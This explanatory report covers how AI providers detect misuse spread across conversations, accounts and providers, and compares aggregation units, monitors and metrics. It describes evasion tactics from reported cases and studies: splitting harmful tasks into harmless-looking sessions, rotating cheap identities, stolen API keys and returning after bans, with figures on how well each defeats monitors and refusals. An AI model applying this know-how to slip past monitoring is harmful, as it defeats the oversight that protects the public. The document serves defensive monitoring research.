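# Choosing the unit of aggregation for detecting distributed AI misuse

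## What is distributed AI misuse, and what is a unit of aggregation?

Distributed AI misuse is harmful use of an AI service spread over several conversations, accounts or providers, so that the harm is visible only when they are viewed together. AI providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI automatically check for misuse, usually one conversation at a time. To find distributed misuse, a provider has to decide which conversations to examine together. The unit of aggregation is the entity or group for which the provider combines evidence before making a judgment: a user, an organisation, a payment method, a cluster of accounts under one operator, or a set of similar tasks.

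In a hypothetical case, one operator wants a phishing kit, meaning a fake login page plus the messages and software needed to use it. The operator opens five accounts and uses each one to request a different piece of the kit, which looks like ordinary web or email work. Over a week the accounts hold fourteen conversations, and an ordinary monitor flags none of them. Accounts 1, 2 and 3 are billed to one card, and accounts 4 and 5 to another. All five pieces concern the same company's staff portal.

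| The provider groups by | What it sees |
|---|---|
| Session | Fourteen harmless conversations |
| Account | Five new customers with two or three small jobs each |
| Card | One payer with three accounts and three pieces of the kit; another payer with two accounts and the other two pieces |
| Task | All five pieces, mixed in with the work of forty web developers and two firms that train staff to spot phishing |

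Grouping by payment card shows unusual activity but misses part of the kit. Grouping by task captures the whole kit but also includes forty-two innocent customers. Treating the operator as two unrelated payers is a wrong split, and treating the web developers as accomplices would be a wrong merge.

### What a provider can observe

The most informative evidence is the text itself: prompts, the model's outputs, uploaded files and any calls the model makes to outside tools. The text comes with identifiers. Each session belongs to an account, and most business accounts belong to an organisation. A program that connects without a person present uses an API key, a secret string that replaces a login. Users provide an email address and often a phone number when they sign up, and card details when they pay. Every connection includes a network address and some details of the device or software, and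 every event has a time.

Operators know this, and they can buy many of these identifiers new. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards, foreign phone numbers and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. It also describes operators' mistakes, such as two surveillance operations using the same commercial VPN exit. An identifier can also point to the wrong person. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, so that the traffic blended with that of the keys' rightful owners.

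Providers never receive some of the evidence of misuse, and they do not keep all of what they receive. Under a zero-data-retention agreement, the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs, and Anthropic found a platform for virologists that used such a service to hide content. A company that builds an app on OpenAI's models appears to OpenAI as one organisation, however many people use the app, unless it attaches a separate identifier to each user. A provider also cannot see another AI company's logs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that operators may use different models at different points in their work, and when those models belong to different companies, no unit of aggregation inside one company can cover all of that work.

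### How an ordinary monitor scores one session

A session is one conversation or agent run with its own context, which is the text the model can read. An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running code, to complete a task. A monitor is a second system that reads the session and flags harm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by what part of the transcript it sees, at which messages it gives a verdict, and how it computes a suspicion score. The monitor raises a flag if the score reaches a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also disturbs more harmless users.

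Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that an attacker can get around such safeguards by making small, harmless-looking requests in many independent queries. Some of the same researchers later measured how well a monitor detects such attacks in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). The monitor reads the newest request and the conversation so far, and returns a number from 0 to 1. When an attack sat inside one context, the monitor caught essentially all of them while flagging 5 percent of harmless sessions. When the researchers built a system that spread hacking exercises over separate accounts, the monitor caught about 20 percent at modest false alarm rates.

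A more capable model that still scores one session at a time would help less than one might expect. If the work in a session is harmless on its own, a low score is correct. The information needed to detect the misuse is in transcripts that belong, or appear to belong, to other people.

The refusals that developers train into models have the same weakness. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models by giving them the components of two harmful projects all in one prompt, one after another in a single conversation, or each in a fresh session. A run counted as a success for the attacker if it yielded at least half of the project. Over 1,080 runs, the average success rate was 18.7 percent with one prompt, 26 percent with one conversation, and 37.4 percent with separate sessions. The increase varied by model, and splitting the work made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro and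 GPT-5.4.

Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested on a small scale whether a Claude model could catch attacks by reading every message from every session, in order, in one long call. The model's ability to catch attacks fell by roughly half when the test moved from attacks diluted among other messages to attacks rewritten so that no single session gave them away. The text fitted comfortably in the model's context window, so truncation was not the cause. The result is only a first indication, because each set had 54 scenarios and the test used one family of models. A provider with millions of users could not run such a call anyway. It needs a stateful monitor, which keeps evidence from earlier sessions and uses it to judge new ones, and a rule for whose evidence to keep together.

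Providers already do some of this. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, OpenAI said it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company improved how its safeguards handle context from more than one conversation and gave its monitors a wider view of high-risk users.

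### Four patterns of distributed misuse

Misuse can be distributed in several ways, and they leave different things for a provider to add up.

In the phishing example, parts combine into a harmful whole. In Pramod and colleagues' formal version, a user splits a harmful goal *h* into requests *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ that together suffice for *h*, while no single request does. According to Anthropic, an Iranian operator worked this way through free accounts in 16 organisations with one operator each. Claude, Anthropic's model, refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less well once the operator broke the work into smaller sessions. A weapons cell in Yemen also split its work over sessions, as did the attackers in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. To detect this pattern, the provider has to collect *different* pieces, because extra copies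 of the same piece, such as a login page, do not make a phishing kit more complete.

Volume can also be evidence of misuse. A China-based studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps, and in two weeks of April 2026 these personas talked with at least 25,000 real users. Anthropic counted about 2.36 million messages. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single chat showed the fraud or how the studio made money from it. A unit of aggregation that holds only a small share of the traffic will miss the evidence in the total volume. Distillation campaigns, in which one company queries another's model on a huge scale to train its own, also fit this pattern.

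Banned operators also come back. In May 2026 Anthropic shut down the accounts behind the virologists' platform, where some users worked on making a virus more transmissible. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. The new accounts may do nothing alarming at first, so the provider has to judge them by the old accounts' record. That requires a unit of aggregation that still links the accounts after the operator changes name, email address and payment card.

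The last pattern is a covert campaign run from many accounts. Someone in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce invented political news, in fixed batches of fifteen headlines, three stories and fifteen image prompts. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines. The operator wrote openly that the news was fake, so a session monitor had a reasonable chance of catching any one account, but the rotation hid the size of the operation and the fact that one person ran it. Social media platforms have long dealt with a similar problem they call coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which networks of accounts work together while misleading others about who they are.

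An operation that looks like a network on one platform may run from a single account on another. A French advertising agency used one Claude account to run about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 commenting accounts on X. Accounts that look unrelated may also belong to the same operation. Anthropic traced an influence operation to an exiled Iranian opposition movement whose members shared no account infrastructure. Linking their accounts by card or device would have failed, but the same playbook appeared in all their workspaces.

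The patterns overlap in practice. For instance, the dating studio reached Claude through resellers that rotated accounts, so a provider had to work out which accounts carried the studio's messages before counting them.

### The five units

A user account is the smallest unit larger than a session. The provider adds up everything done under one login or user ID. This works as long as the operator keeps using the same account, as Isak and Dressman assume for their detector.

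An organisation is the customer that holds accounts, API keys and projects. It may be a bank with thousands of staff or, as in the Iranian case, one person with a free account.

A payment method ties together the accounts that the same card or other means of payment funds, whatever names they carry.

A cluster is a group of accounts that the provider infers are run by one operator. The provider bases this inference on linking signals, which are observable features that two accounts share, such as a payment card, a device or a prompt template. Security researchers use the term "Sybil accounts" for accounts that appear to belong to different people but are run by one operator.

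When the unit of aggregation is a set of similar tasks, the provider ignores identity and matches requests by a task signature, which is a recurring pattern in what accounts ask for or obtain. For example, Brown and colleagues grouped requests from different users by the similarity of their content in their 2026 experiments.

### Who gets judged and who loses access

A provider can restrict a different unit from the one it uses to add up evidence. Under its *Safety checks* for GPT-5, OpenAI sorts individual requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches high levels gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually past seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. One employee or app user can therefore cause everybody to lose access.

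Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if a developer gives each end user a distinct identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the offending user, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the entire organisation. Suspending one user spares the others but is easier to evade, so OpenAI's *Safety checks* tell developers to stop blocked users from opening a new account.

Anthropic often works in the other direction, starting from one bad account and looking for others linked to it. In its weapons cases it set out to ban every account that it could link to the actor, and in several other cases it removed the organisation as well. This shuts down operations that would otherwise continue from another account, but it also raises the question of whether an actor's other accounts are part of the misuse. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian freelance team that was building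 software for armed drones, and eight of the nine had been used only for ordinary freelance work. A ban on the team would cover those eight accounts, but a rule that bans accounts for how they were used would not.

An account can also be too broad a unit, because many people may share it. Anthropic found an account on which a customer had drafted, in about an hour, a grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus. The account belonged to a reseller and served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so closing it would cut off all of them.

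Enforcement can be milder than a ban. OpenAI makes its Astra model refuse a broader range of risky cybersecurity requests from accounts it rates as higher risk, which harms a wrongly suspected customer less than closing the account would.

### Recall, precision and false positive rate

Suppose a provider has 10,000 accounts, and 20 of them belong to people misusing the service. A detector flags 15 of those 20 accounts and 100 of the other 9,980, for a total of 115.

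- Recall is the share of harmful items that the detector catches: 15 / 20 = 75 percent.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful: 15 / 115, or about 13 percent.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags: 100 / 9,980, or about 1 percent.

At a false positive rate of 1 percent, nearly seven in eight flagged accounts are innocent, because innocent accounts outnumber misusing ones by 499 to 1. If misuse were ten times as common, the same detector would have much higher precision. Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall, because misuse is much rarer in the world than in a benchmark. They report recall with the false positive rate held below 10 percent, a limit that looks lenient for a live service.

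Recall and false positive rates also depend on what is counted. In their 2026 experiments, Brown and colleagues measured recall by campaign and false positives by conversation. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, their stateful monitor reached 65.8 percent recall at a false positive rate of 1.47 percent, against 55 percent for the best ordinary monitor at the same rate. A 1.47 percent rate means that about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations include a refusal. A campaign counted as caught once the monitor had denied one harmful request, even if the rest went through.

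In the phishing kit example, a provider that follows the first card and bans accounts 1, 2 and 3 has a recall of 100 percent by campaign but 60 percent by account, and the operator still has two working logins.

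## What makes one unit better than another?

In the phishing kit example, grouping by card led to a wrong split, and grouping by task could lead to wrong merges. A provider can compare units on five tests:

- how often the unit splits one operator's activity
- how often it merges strangers
- what an operator must pay to obtain one more of it, such as one more account or card
- how soon the link between an operator's accounts becomes visible
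- how much personal data the provider needs in order to use it

A unit that does well on one test often does badly on another. For instance, if a provider links accounts on thin evidence, it will split few operators across separate units but group many unrelated users together.

### Measuring wrong splits and wrong merges

Database researchers have worked on both errors for decades. They call the task of deciding which records refer to the same person, company or object entity resolution. For example, US patents carry no unique identifier for inventors, so one inventor may appear under two spellings and two inventors may share a name. For an AI provider, accounts correspond to patent records and operators to inventors.

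The most common measures count pairs. *A Practioner's Guide to Evaluating Entity Resolution Results* (Barnes, 2015) defines pairwise precision as the share of the pairs a system grouped together that actually belong together, and pairwise recall as the share of the pairs that belong together that the system grouped. Wrong merges lower precision, and wrong splits lower recall. These measures cover only whether accounts are grouped correctly, not whether anyone has misused them.

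Another common measure, purity, is the share of accounts that belong to the best-represented owner in their group. Inverse purity is the share of accounts that are in the group containing the most accounts from their owner. *Adaptive Graph Refinement and Label Propagation with LLMs for Cost-Effective Entity Resolution* (2026) combines the two into one score, since purity falls when different owners' accounts are wrongly merged and inverse purity falls when one owner's accounts are wrongly split.

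Suppose each of the 42 innocent customers in the phishing example has one account and one card. The operator has five accounts, so there are 47 accounts and 43 owners in total.

| Grouping | Pairwise precision | Pairwise recall | Purity | Inverse purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | undefined (no pairs) | 0% (0 of 10) | 100% | 91% |
| Card | 100% (4 of 4) | 40% (4 of 10) | 100% | 96% |
| Task | 0.9% (10 of 1,081) | 100% (10 of 10) | 11% | 100% |

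Grouping by account gets perfect purity without linking anything, which is why Barnes warns against using purity alone. The 91 percent for inverse purity is also misleading. It is high even though grouping by account separates all of the operator's accounts, because 42 of the 43 owners have a single account that no method could split. On a real service, innocent customers outnumber operators by far more, so almost any average over all accounts will look good.

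A provider therefore needs separate figures for operators, but it should not get them by testing on operators' accounts alone. Binette, Baek and colleagues (2024) point out in *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* that restricting the data to the subgroup of interest hides false links between that subgroup and everyone else. For example, if a provider tested its linking rule only on accounts it had already banned, the test could not reveal any innocent customers the rule had wrongly linked to those accounts.

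Counting pairs also gives large groups disproportionate weight, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size. An operator with 100 accounts has 4,950 pairs, the same as 495 operators with five accounts each combined. A provider could link one big distillation campaign correctly, miss hundreds of small phishing crews and still report good recall.

For these reasons, *A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation* (Cappelli, Colavizza and Peroni, 2026) scores the two errors separately, as lumping error and splitting error. In its made-up example with six authors, a system that only split authors scored 0.63 on pairwise F1, and one that only merged them scored 0.38. Readers can't tell from F1 alone which kind of mistake each system made, but they can from the separate scores. The first system had a lumping error of 0 and a splitting error of 0.25,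 while the second had a lumping error of 0.40 and a splitting error of 0.

Cappelli and colleagues prefer systems that split, because false associations are hard to correct later and splits can usually be fixed. That seems right for bans, where a wrong merge can get an innocent customer banned. The preference is less convincing for deciding which accounts an analyst should review together. The analyst can set aside the forty-two web developers and training firms, but may never notice an operator whose accounts are spread across five groups.

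### Why small tests flatter a unit

Wrong merges become more common as a service grows. In *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms*, Binette, York and colleagues (2022) explain that the opportunities for false links grow with the square of the number of records. In a toy experiment, they ran a method whose true precision on the whole dataset was 52 percent. When they scored it the usual way on small samples, most precision estimates were close to 100 percent and none was below 80, because the samples lacked most of the similar names that the method had wrongly linked.

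A provider that tests a linking signal on a thousand accounts may underestimate how often it links strangers. The sample may contain no two strangers behind the same VPN exit, while the full service contains thousands. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (Lauren, White and colleagues, 2026) notes that the risk of merging distinct people rises with population size. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) describes how a single false link can join unrelated groups into one.

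Starting from individual accounts gives a better estimate. In Binette and colleagues' 2024 method, staff draw records at random, find every other record of the same owner, and compare the result with the system's group. They note which records the system wrongly included and which it missed. Completing one group shows whether a large number of pairs match. For example, finding all ten of an owner's records in a database of 1,000,010 identifies 45 pairs that match and ten million that do not.

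The same paper defines two rates that a provider could use to judge a linking signal before relying on it. The homonymy rate is the fraction of owners who share a label with another owner. The name variation rate is the fraction of owners who appear under more than one label. If the label is a payment card, a high homonymy rate predicts that different owners will be wrongly merged, perhaps because families and companies share cards. A high name variation rate predicts that owners who use several cards will be wrongly split.

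Inventors, however, do not try to hide which patents are theirs. An analyst who reconstructs an operator's accounts will find the ones the operator failed to keep apart, so measured recall will probably be too high. Even for patents, the 2022 study warned that its estimates might be slightly optimistic, because staff started from the system's own groups and were unlikely to find every error. When the correct grouping is unknown, a provider can still compare two linking rules using the method in *Case Count Metric for Comparative Analysis of Entity Resolution Results* (2026), which counts how many groups merge or split when one rule replaces the other. These counts do not show which rule is right.

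### Adding up weak evidence

Wrong splits and wrong merges matter because they weaken the evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that a session monitor raises weak flags, each too minor to act on. A harmless account produces an average of 0.2 flags a month, at random times and independently of other accounts, so its monthly count follows a Poisson distribution. An operator with ten accounts produces 20 extra flags in a month, two on each account.

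Looking at accounts one by one does not help much. The chance that a harmless account shows two or more flags is 1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2), or about 1.75 percent. In a million accounts, about 17,500 harmless ones would show that many flags, along with the operator's ten.

The right ten accounts have 22 flags in total, while ten harmless accounts would produce two on average. The chance that ten harmless accounts produce 20 or more is about 6 in 100 trillion.

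A provider has to group accounts by something other than their flags, such as a shared card. Any ten of the 17,500 accounts with two or more flags have at least 20 flags between them, so a provider that groups accounts because they have flags will find a very large number of false rings.

The evidence also weakens when the unit is too large. If *A* is the number of extra flags and *N* is the number of accounts in the unit, then harmless accounts produce 0.2*N* flags on average. For a Poisson count, the standard deviation, which is the typical size of the random fluctuation, is the square root of that average. Dividing the extra flags by it gives

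*z* = *A* / √(*N* × 0.2).

| Accounts in the unit | Expected harmless flags | Standard deviation | *z* for 20 extra flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.4 | about 14 |
| 100 | 20 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 45 | 0.45 |

In a unit of 10,000 accounts, such as a university or a large reseller, the number of harmless flags rises or falls by about 45 from month to month, so 20 more from the operator would go unnoticed. In a unit of 100 accounts, the operator still stands out, because only about one harmless unit in 19,000 would reach 40 flags by chance.

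Splitting weakens the evidence too, but more slowly. If the provider sees the operator as two unrelated groups of five accounts, each group has ten extra flags and a *z* of 10. A provider can therefore tolerate some splitting and some merging. The formula becomes unreliable at the extremes. For one account with two extra flags, it also gives 4.5, yet one harmless account in 57 has that many flags. When the expected count is this small, a provider should calculate the Poisson probability directly.

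Brown and colleagues saw dilution in their simulated traffic. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, their stateful monitor caught 81 to 87 percent of campaigns at false positive rates of roughly 2 to 3 percent. With a hundred for each harmful one, catching 85 percent required a false positive rate of 4.3 percent.

### When harmless accounts are not independent or alike

Harmless accounts often raise flags together. A security course may give 200 students the same exercise, or a monitor may misclassify a popular new tool. If the flags of any two accounts in a unit have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is 1 + (*N* − 1)ρ times what it would be if the flags were independent. A correlation of only 0.01 lowers *z* from 4.5 to 3.2 for 100 accounts, and from 0.45 to 0.04 for 10,000 accounts. In large units, the fluctuations grow almost in proportion to *N*, so adding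 accounts no longer averages them out.

Grouping by task is especially prone to this problem because it puts accounts that do similar things together. If the monitor treats login pages as suspicious, it will flag all forty web developers.

Accounts also vary in how much they are used. Suppose the average stays at 0.2 flags a month, but one account in ten is heavily used and averages 1.1 flags, while the rest average 0.1. The share of harmless accounts with two or more flags rises from 1.75 to 3.4 percent, and most of those accounts are heavily used. A provider can correct for this by calculating each unit's expected flags from its own traffic, for example with a rate per thousand messages, and using that number in place of *N* × 0.2.

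Counting flags suits misuse that shows up as volume, but when the provider is looking for a complete set of pieces, large units cause a different kind of false alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that a harmless account has a 1 percent chance of asking for each of the five pieces of a phishing kit, independently of the other pieces and accounts. The chance that ten harmless accounts together ask for all five is about 8 in a million, but for 500 accounts it is 97 percent. A detector that tracks which pieces have been requested, as Isak and Dressman's does for each user, would flag nearly every organisation of that size if it pooled the organisation's accounts.

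### What one more identity costs

An operator who can cheaply obtain another account, card or company can spread requests so that the activity on each one stays below the provider's threshold. Suppose each new identity costs *c* and lasts for *k* requests before the provider bans it or the operator has to drop it. A campaign of *R* requests then needs about *R*/*k* identities and costs about *cR*/*k*. Aggregating by that unit deters the operator only if this cost exceeds what the campaign is worth.

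For example, if a campaign needs 100,000 requests and each identity costs $2 and lasts for 1,000 requests, the operator needs 100 identities and pays $200. If the campaign is worth $5,000 to the operator, the provider would have to raise the price of an identity above $50 or cut its useful life below 40 requests to make the campaign unprofitable. Better detection shortens the useful life of an identity. A wider ban does too, because closing all of an operator's linked accounts at once includes accounts that have hardly been used.

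Margolin and Levine (2008), in *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack*, express the same idea as a ratio. An attack is profitable only if the value of the goal divided by the cost of an identity exceeds a critical value, which depends on the system and on what the attacker wants. In the calculation above, that critical value is *R*/*k*, the number of identities the campaign needs.

Cost therefore deters large campaigns much better than small ones. The phishing kit took fourteen conversations, and no plausible price for an account would make that expensive. Even a large campaign can be cheap. If each of the dating studio's accounts had lasted 1,000 messages, and its only expense had been phone verification at 26 cents an account, its 2.36 million messages would have cost about $610.

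The 26 cents is a recent average price for verifying a US phone number by text message, and the UK figure is 10 cents. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) use both prices in *Identity Amortization*, a study of accounts that share one resource. If a phone number costs *K* and can verify *m* accounts, and each account has further costs of *c*′, then an account costs *K*/*m* + *c*′ rather than *K* + *c*′ when the operator uses the number fully. At 2013 and 2014 prices, with five accounts per SIM card, a defender who assumed one number per account would have overestimated the operator's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. These results come from a model because nobody has published a matching set of current prices.

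Raising prices can also burden the wrong people. In the same model, an honest user buys a single verification code while the operator buys SIM cards in bulk, so a higher code price raises costs only for the honest user. At the higher of two SIM prices, limiting each number to three accounts removed the operator's saving at no extra cost to a person with one account. Some of the burden would fall on people who have good reasons to keep several accounts on one number.

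A one-time price also deters operators less the longer they use an identity. Maleki and colleagues show in a second paper, *Beyond Identity Creation* (2026), that an identity that costs *K* and lasts *T* periods costs only *K*/*T* per period. A phone number bought for 26 cents and used for a year costs about 2 cents a month. Limits on how fast people can open accounts do not solve this, because a patient operator can accumulate accounts over time. Margolin and Levine proposed charging a recurring fee for every active identity. Maleki and colleagues note that such a fee ties identities to financial accounts, so it shuts out or exposes some honest users.

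The meaning of *c* depends on the unit. For an account, it may be little more than the cost of an email address. For a cluster, it is the cost of replacing every linking signal at once, including the card, device and connection. Isak and Dressman suggest that payment methods, device fingerprints and network addresses are harder to spread across accounts than user IDs, but they leave testing this to future work. When a provider groups by task, a new identity doesn't help the operator. The operator has to change the requests themselves, so *cR*/*k* no longer describes the cost.

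Operators who share one card or phone number among many accounts save money, but they leave a link that the provider may be able to see. They can remove the link by buying everything new for each account, but then they pay full price.

### How soon the link appears, and what data it takes

A link that appears after the operator has finished can support a ban but cannot prevent the harm. Sign-up and payment signals can appear early. In the phishing example, the provider could connect accounts 1 and 2 as soon as the operator paid for the second with the same card, before that account made any requests. Grouping by task cannot connect two accounts until both have made a request, and even then, one login page and one email template may look like ordinary work. But an early link between accounts is not evidence of misuse by itself, so the provider still has to wait for enough suspicious activity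 to accumulate.

Brown and colleagues measured delay as the number of harmful turns before the monitor flagged one, and counted the delay for a missed campaign as the full length of the attack. In one comparison with a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the near-worst-case delay was 25.4 harmful turns for the stateful monitor and 37.2 for the ordinary one. Splitting a campaign across units can also cause delay. Testers could make one campaign fall into several neighbouring content clusters, which postponed review, so the researchers compared each request with a set of related clusters.

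How early a provider can see a link also depends on how long it keeps records. If an operator opens a new account every three months, a provider that deletes device records after one month will not connect the accounts.

The amount of personal data a unit requires depends on what the provider collects, how long it keeps it, and whose data it must compare. Following one account requires only that customer's history. Grouping by card uses a payment record the provider usually has, but the provider must compare that record across customers. Clusters may require device and network data from everyone, including the great majority who have only one account. Grouping by task can work without names or cards, but the provider must process what people wrote. Even a simple limit on accounts per phone number requires the provider to record which accounts used which number.

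Reducing one of the other errors often takes more data. A provider that groups by task would probably also have to look at users' payment cards, devices or other conversations to tell the phishing operator from forty web developers who build similar pages.

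## How much misuse can be found by following one user account?

A provider that follows accounts keeps a running record for each one and judges every new session against it. In 2025, Brown and colleagues tested a record of each user's most suspicious prompts. In 2026, Isak and Dressman tested a record of what each user has obtained. Both tests put all of an operator's sessions under one user ID, so they show how much misuse a detector can find when the operator never changes accounts.

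### Keeping the most suspicious prompts

The simplest record is a rolling window of the user's last few dozen queries, which a classifier reads together. In Brown and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, this worked well when about half of the queries were harmful but failed when harmless queries filled most of the history, because the earlier harmful ones dropped out of the window.

The proposed alternative is a buffer that holds a fixed number of prompts per user. One model scores each prompt for harm separately, and the buffer keeps the user's highest-scoring prompts, however old they are. When a new query arrives, a judge model reads the whole buffer, ordered from most to least harmful, and labels the user harmful or benign. If the judge labels the user harmful, the provider refuses the user's later requests.

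The researchers used Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta, as the scorer after fine-tuning it on a fifth of the prompts. They tried both this classifier and Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, as the judge. Each simulated user sent between 10 and 400 queries, and the buffer held up to 30 of them. The harmful users' queries included pieces of dangerous questions that leading models refuse. The harmless users' queries came from a public set of questions about hazardous knowledge that those models almost always answer, so the judge could not identify harmful users by topic alone.

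The researchers report the results as AUC, short for "area under the curve". Each threshold on a detector's scores gives one recall and one false positive rate, and the curve plots recall against the false positive rate for all thresholds. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

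On single prompts from split tasks, Llama Guard had an AUC of 0.60 as released and 0.76 after fine-tuning. Giving the fine-tuned version a user's buffer raised this only to 0.79. Llama-3-70B improved much more, from 0.71 to 0.86. Detection therefore depends on how well the judge can relate the prompts to each other, as well as on collecting them. Both judges date from 2024, and a current model would probably do better.

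An AUC of 0.86 is still modest for a service with few misusers. If the scores of harmful and harmless users follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC catches about 21 percent of misusers when it wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless users. A detector with an AUC of 0.71 catches about 6 percent. On a service with 20 misusers among 10,000 accounts, the better detector would catch about four misusers at that threshold and wrongly flag about 100 harmless users.

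Precision also fell as harmless queries made up more of a harmful user's history. This affected the buffer less than it affected judging each prompt separately, but the false positive rate still rose significantly for every classifier the researchers tried.

As a rough calculation, suppose a user has sent 400 prompts, the buffer holds the 30 with the highest scores, and the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width with an AUC of 0.76. If half of the 400 prompts are harmful, 26 or 27 of the 30 in the buffer will be harmful. If only 20 of the 400 are harmful, the buffer will contain about 6 of them and 24 harmless prompts. Harmful prompts are then four times as common in the buffer as in the user's history, but the judge still has to distinguish this mixture from the 30 worst-looking prompts of an innocent user.

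### Recording what the user has obtained

Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, uses a model that reads only the assistant's outputs in each session and marks which capabilities from a list the user obtained. A capability is something that one step of an attack produces, such as a web form that captures login details. Experts write the list and specify which capabilities each kind of attack requires. Isak and Dressman chose outputs because a user can attach an innocent explanation to almost any prompt, while the output shows what the user received.

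This choice should also help users whose requests the model refuses. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful transcripts and edited the copies so that the agent refuses as soon as the task becomes harmful. Monitors instructed to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these copies on most of the models tested. In Magnet, a refusal should add nothing to the user's record, because the user has received nothing.

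Each session becomes a row of bits, with a 1 for every capability obtained and a 0 for the rest. Magnet joins a user's sessions by bitwise OR, which puts a 1 wherever at least one session has a 1. Suppose an attack needs four components, and a user obtains one in each of three sessions:

1000 OR 0100 OR 0010 = 1110

The user now has three of the four components. If the provider has set the threshold at three, it flags the account after the third session and can show an analyst which components the user has and which one is missing.

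Obtaining the same component again changes nothing, because its bit is already 1. Magnet therefore suits misuse that combines different components, but it would be poor at finding misuse that shows up as volume. The dating studio's 2.36 million messages might have set a few bits on the first day and none after that.

Isak and Dressman tested Magnet on 336 scenarios. The harmless ones came from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and from failed attack attempts. They compared Magnet with a detector that judges each session alone and with a "compression" detector, which keeps the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attacks and asks a model for one verdict on all of them. The compression detector closely resembles Brown and colleagues' buffer. All three detectors used the same judge model.

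| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | Attacks caught | Harmless scenarios flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per session | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% | 75 of 168 | 3 of 168 |
| Compression | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% | 121 of 168 | 7 of 168 |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 95.5% | 84.0% | 126 of 168 | 6 of 168 |

The counts and Magnet's precision are calculated from the published percentages, assuming that half of the scenarios were attacks. In this test, following the user mattered far more than the choice of record. Both methods of combining sessions caught at least 46 more attacks than the per-session detector, while Magnet caught only five more than the compression detector. With 168 attacks, each recall figure has a margin of error of six or seven percentage points, so the test does not establish that Magnet is better.

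The high precision depends on half of the scenarios being attacks. Six false flags among 168 harmless scenarios is a false positive rate of 3.6 percent. With 20 misusers among 10,000 accounts, the same rates would mean catching 15 misusers and flagging about 356 innocent users, for a precision of 4 percent.

A second experiment gives better support for Magnet's design. Isak and Dressman filled the histories of 100 attacks with copies of one session. With 25 copies, the compression detector's recall fell from 59 to 43 percent because the copies displaced other evidence from its 20-place buffer. Magnet's recall fell from 73 to 66 percent. A provider can partly fix the buffer by discarding duplicates, as Brown and colleagues do in their 2026 monitor. The compression detector's recall without the copies was 59 percent here and 72 percent in the main test, which shows how much recall can vary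 between samples of this size.

Adding harmless sessions made little difference to any of the three detectors, whereas harmless queries had clearly weakened Brown and colleagues' buffer. This is probably because ordinary ChatGPT conversations look much less like an attack than questions about hazardous knowledge do.

### What the capability list leaves out

Magnet can find only attacks that an expert has already broken down into components. Isak and Dressman tested two kinds of harm, phishing and making an incendiary device. An expert also planned how to split the test attacks, so the listed components were likely to match the pieces Magnet had to find. An operator who divides the work differently, or who wants something no expert has thought of, may send requests that match few of the listed components. Isak and Dressman compare this to signature-based detection in computer security, which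 recognises known threats precisely but misses new ones.

Magnet keeps every bit permanently so that an operator can't escape detection by working slowly, but innocent customers also accumulate bits over time. Suppose, for illustration, that each session of a web developer has a 1 percent chance of yielding each of four phishing components, independently of the others. The chance that the developer has accumulated at least three of them is 0.3 percent after 10 sessions and 53 percent after 100.

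A provider could let bits expire after some months, or count only components that belong to the same project. Expiry would protect long-standing customers but would also help patient operators. Matching components by project would be more precise, since a real phishing kit has a page and an email that imitate the same company, but the provider would have to keep some of the content as well as the bits.

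### Other tests across sessions

In Azarafrooz's benchmark, a Claude model lost much of its ability to catch attacks when they were rewritten to look harmless. The benchmark also tested a buffer that holds up to 50 messages, selected because they differ most from what the AI agent's rules allow. The same model read either the buffer, the full log, or one session at a time. Each set contained 26 attacks, 14 ordinary harmless scenarios, and 14 harmless scenarios designed to resemble attacks.

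| What the model reads | Attacks caught before rewriting | Attacks caught after rewriting | Attack-like harmless scenarios flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| Buffer of 50 messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

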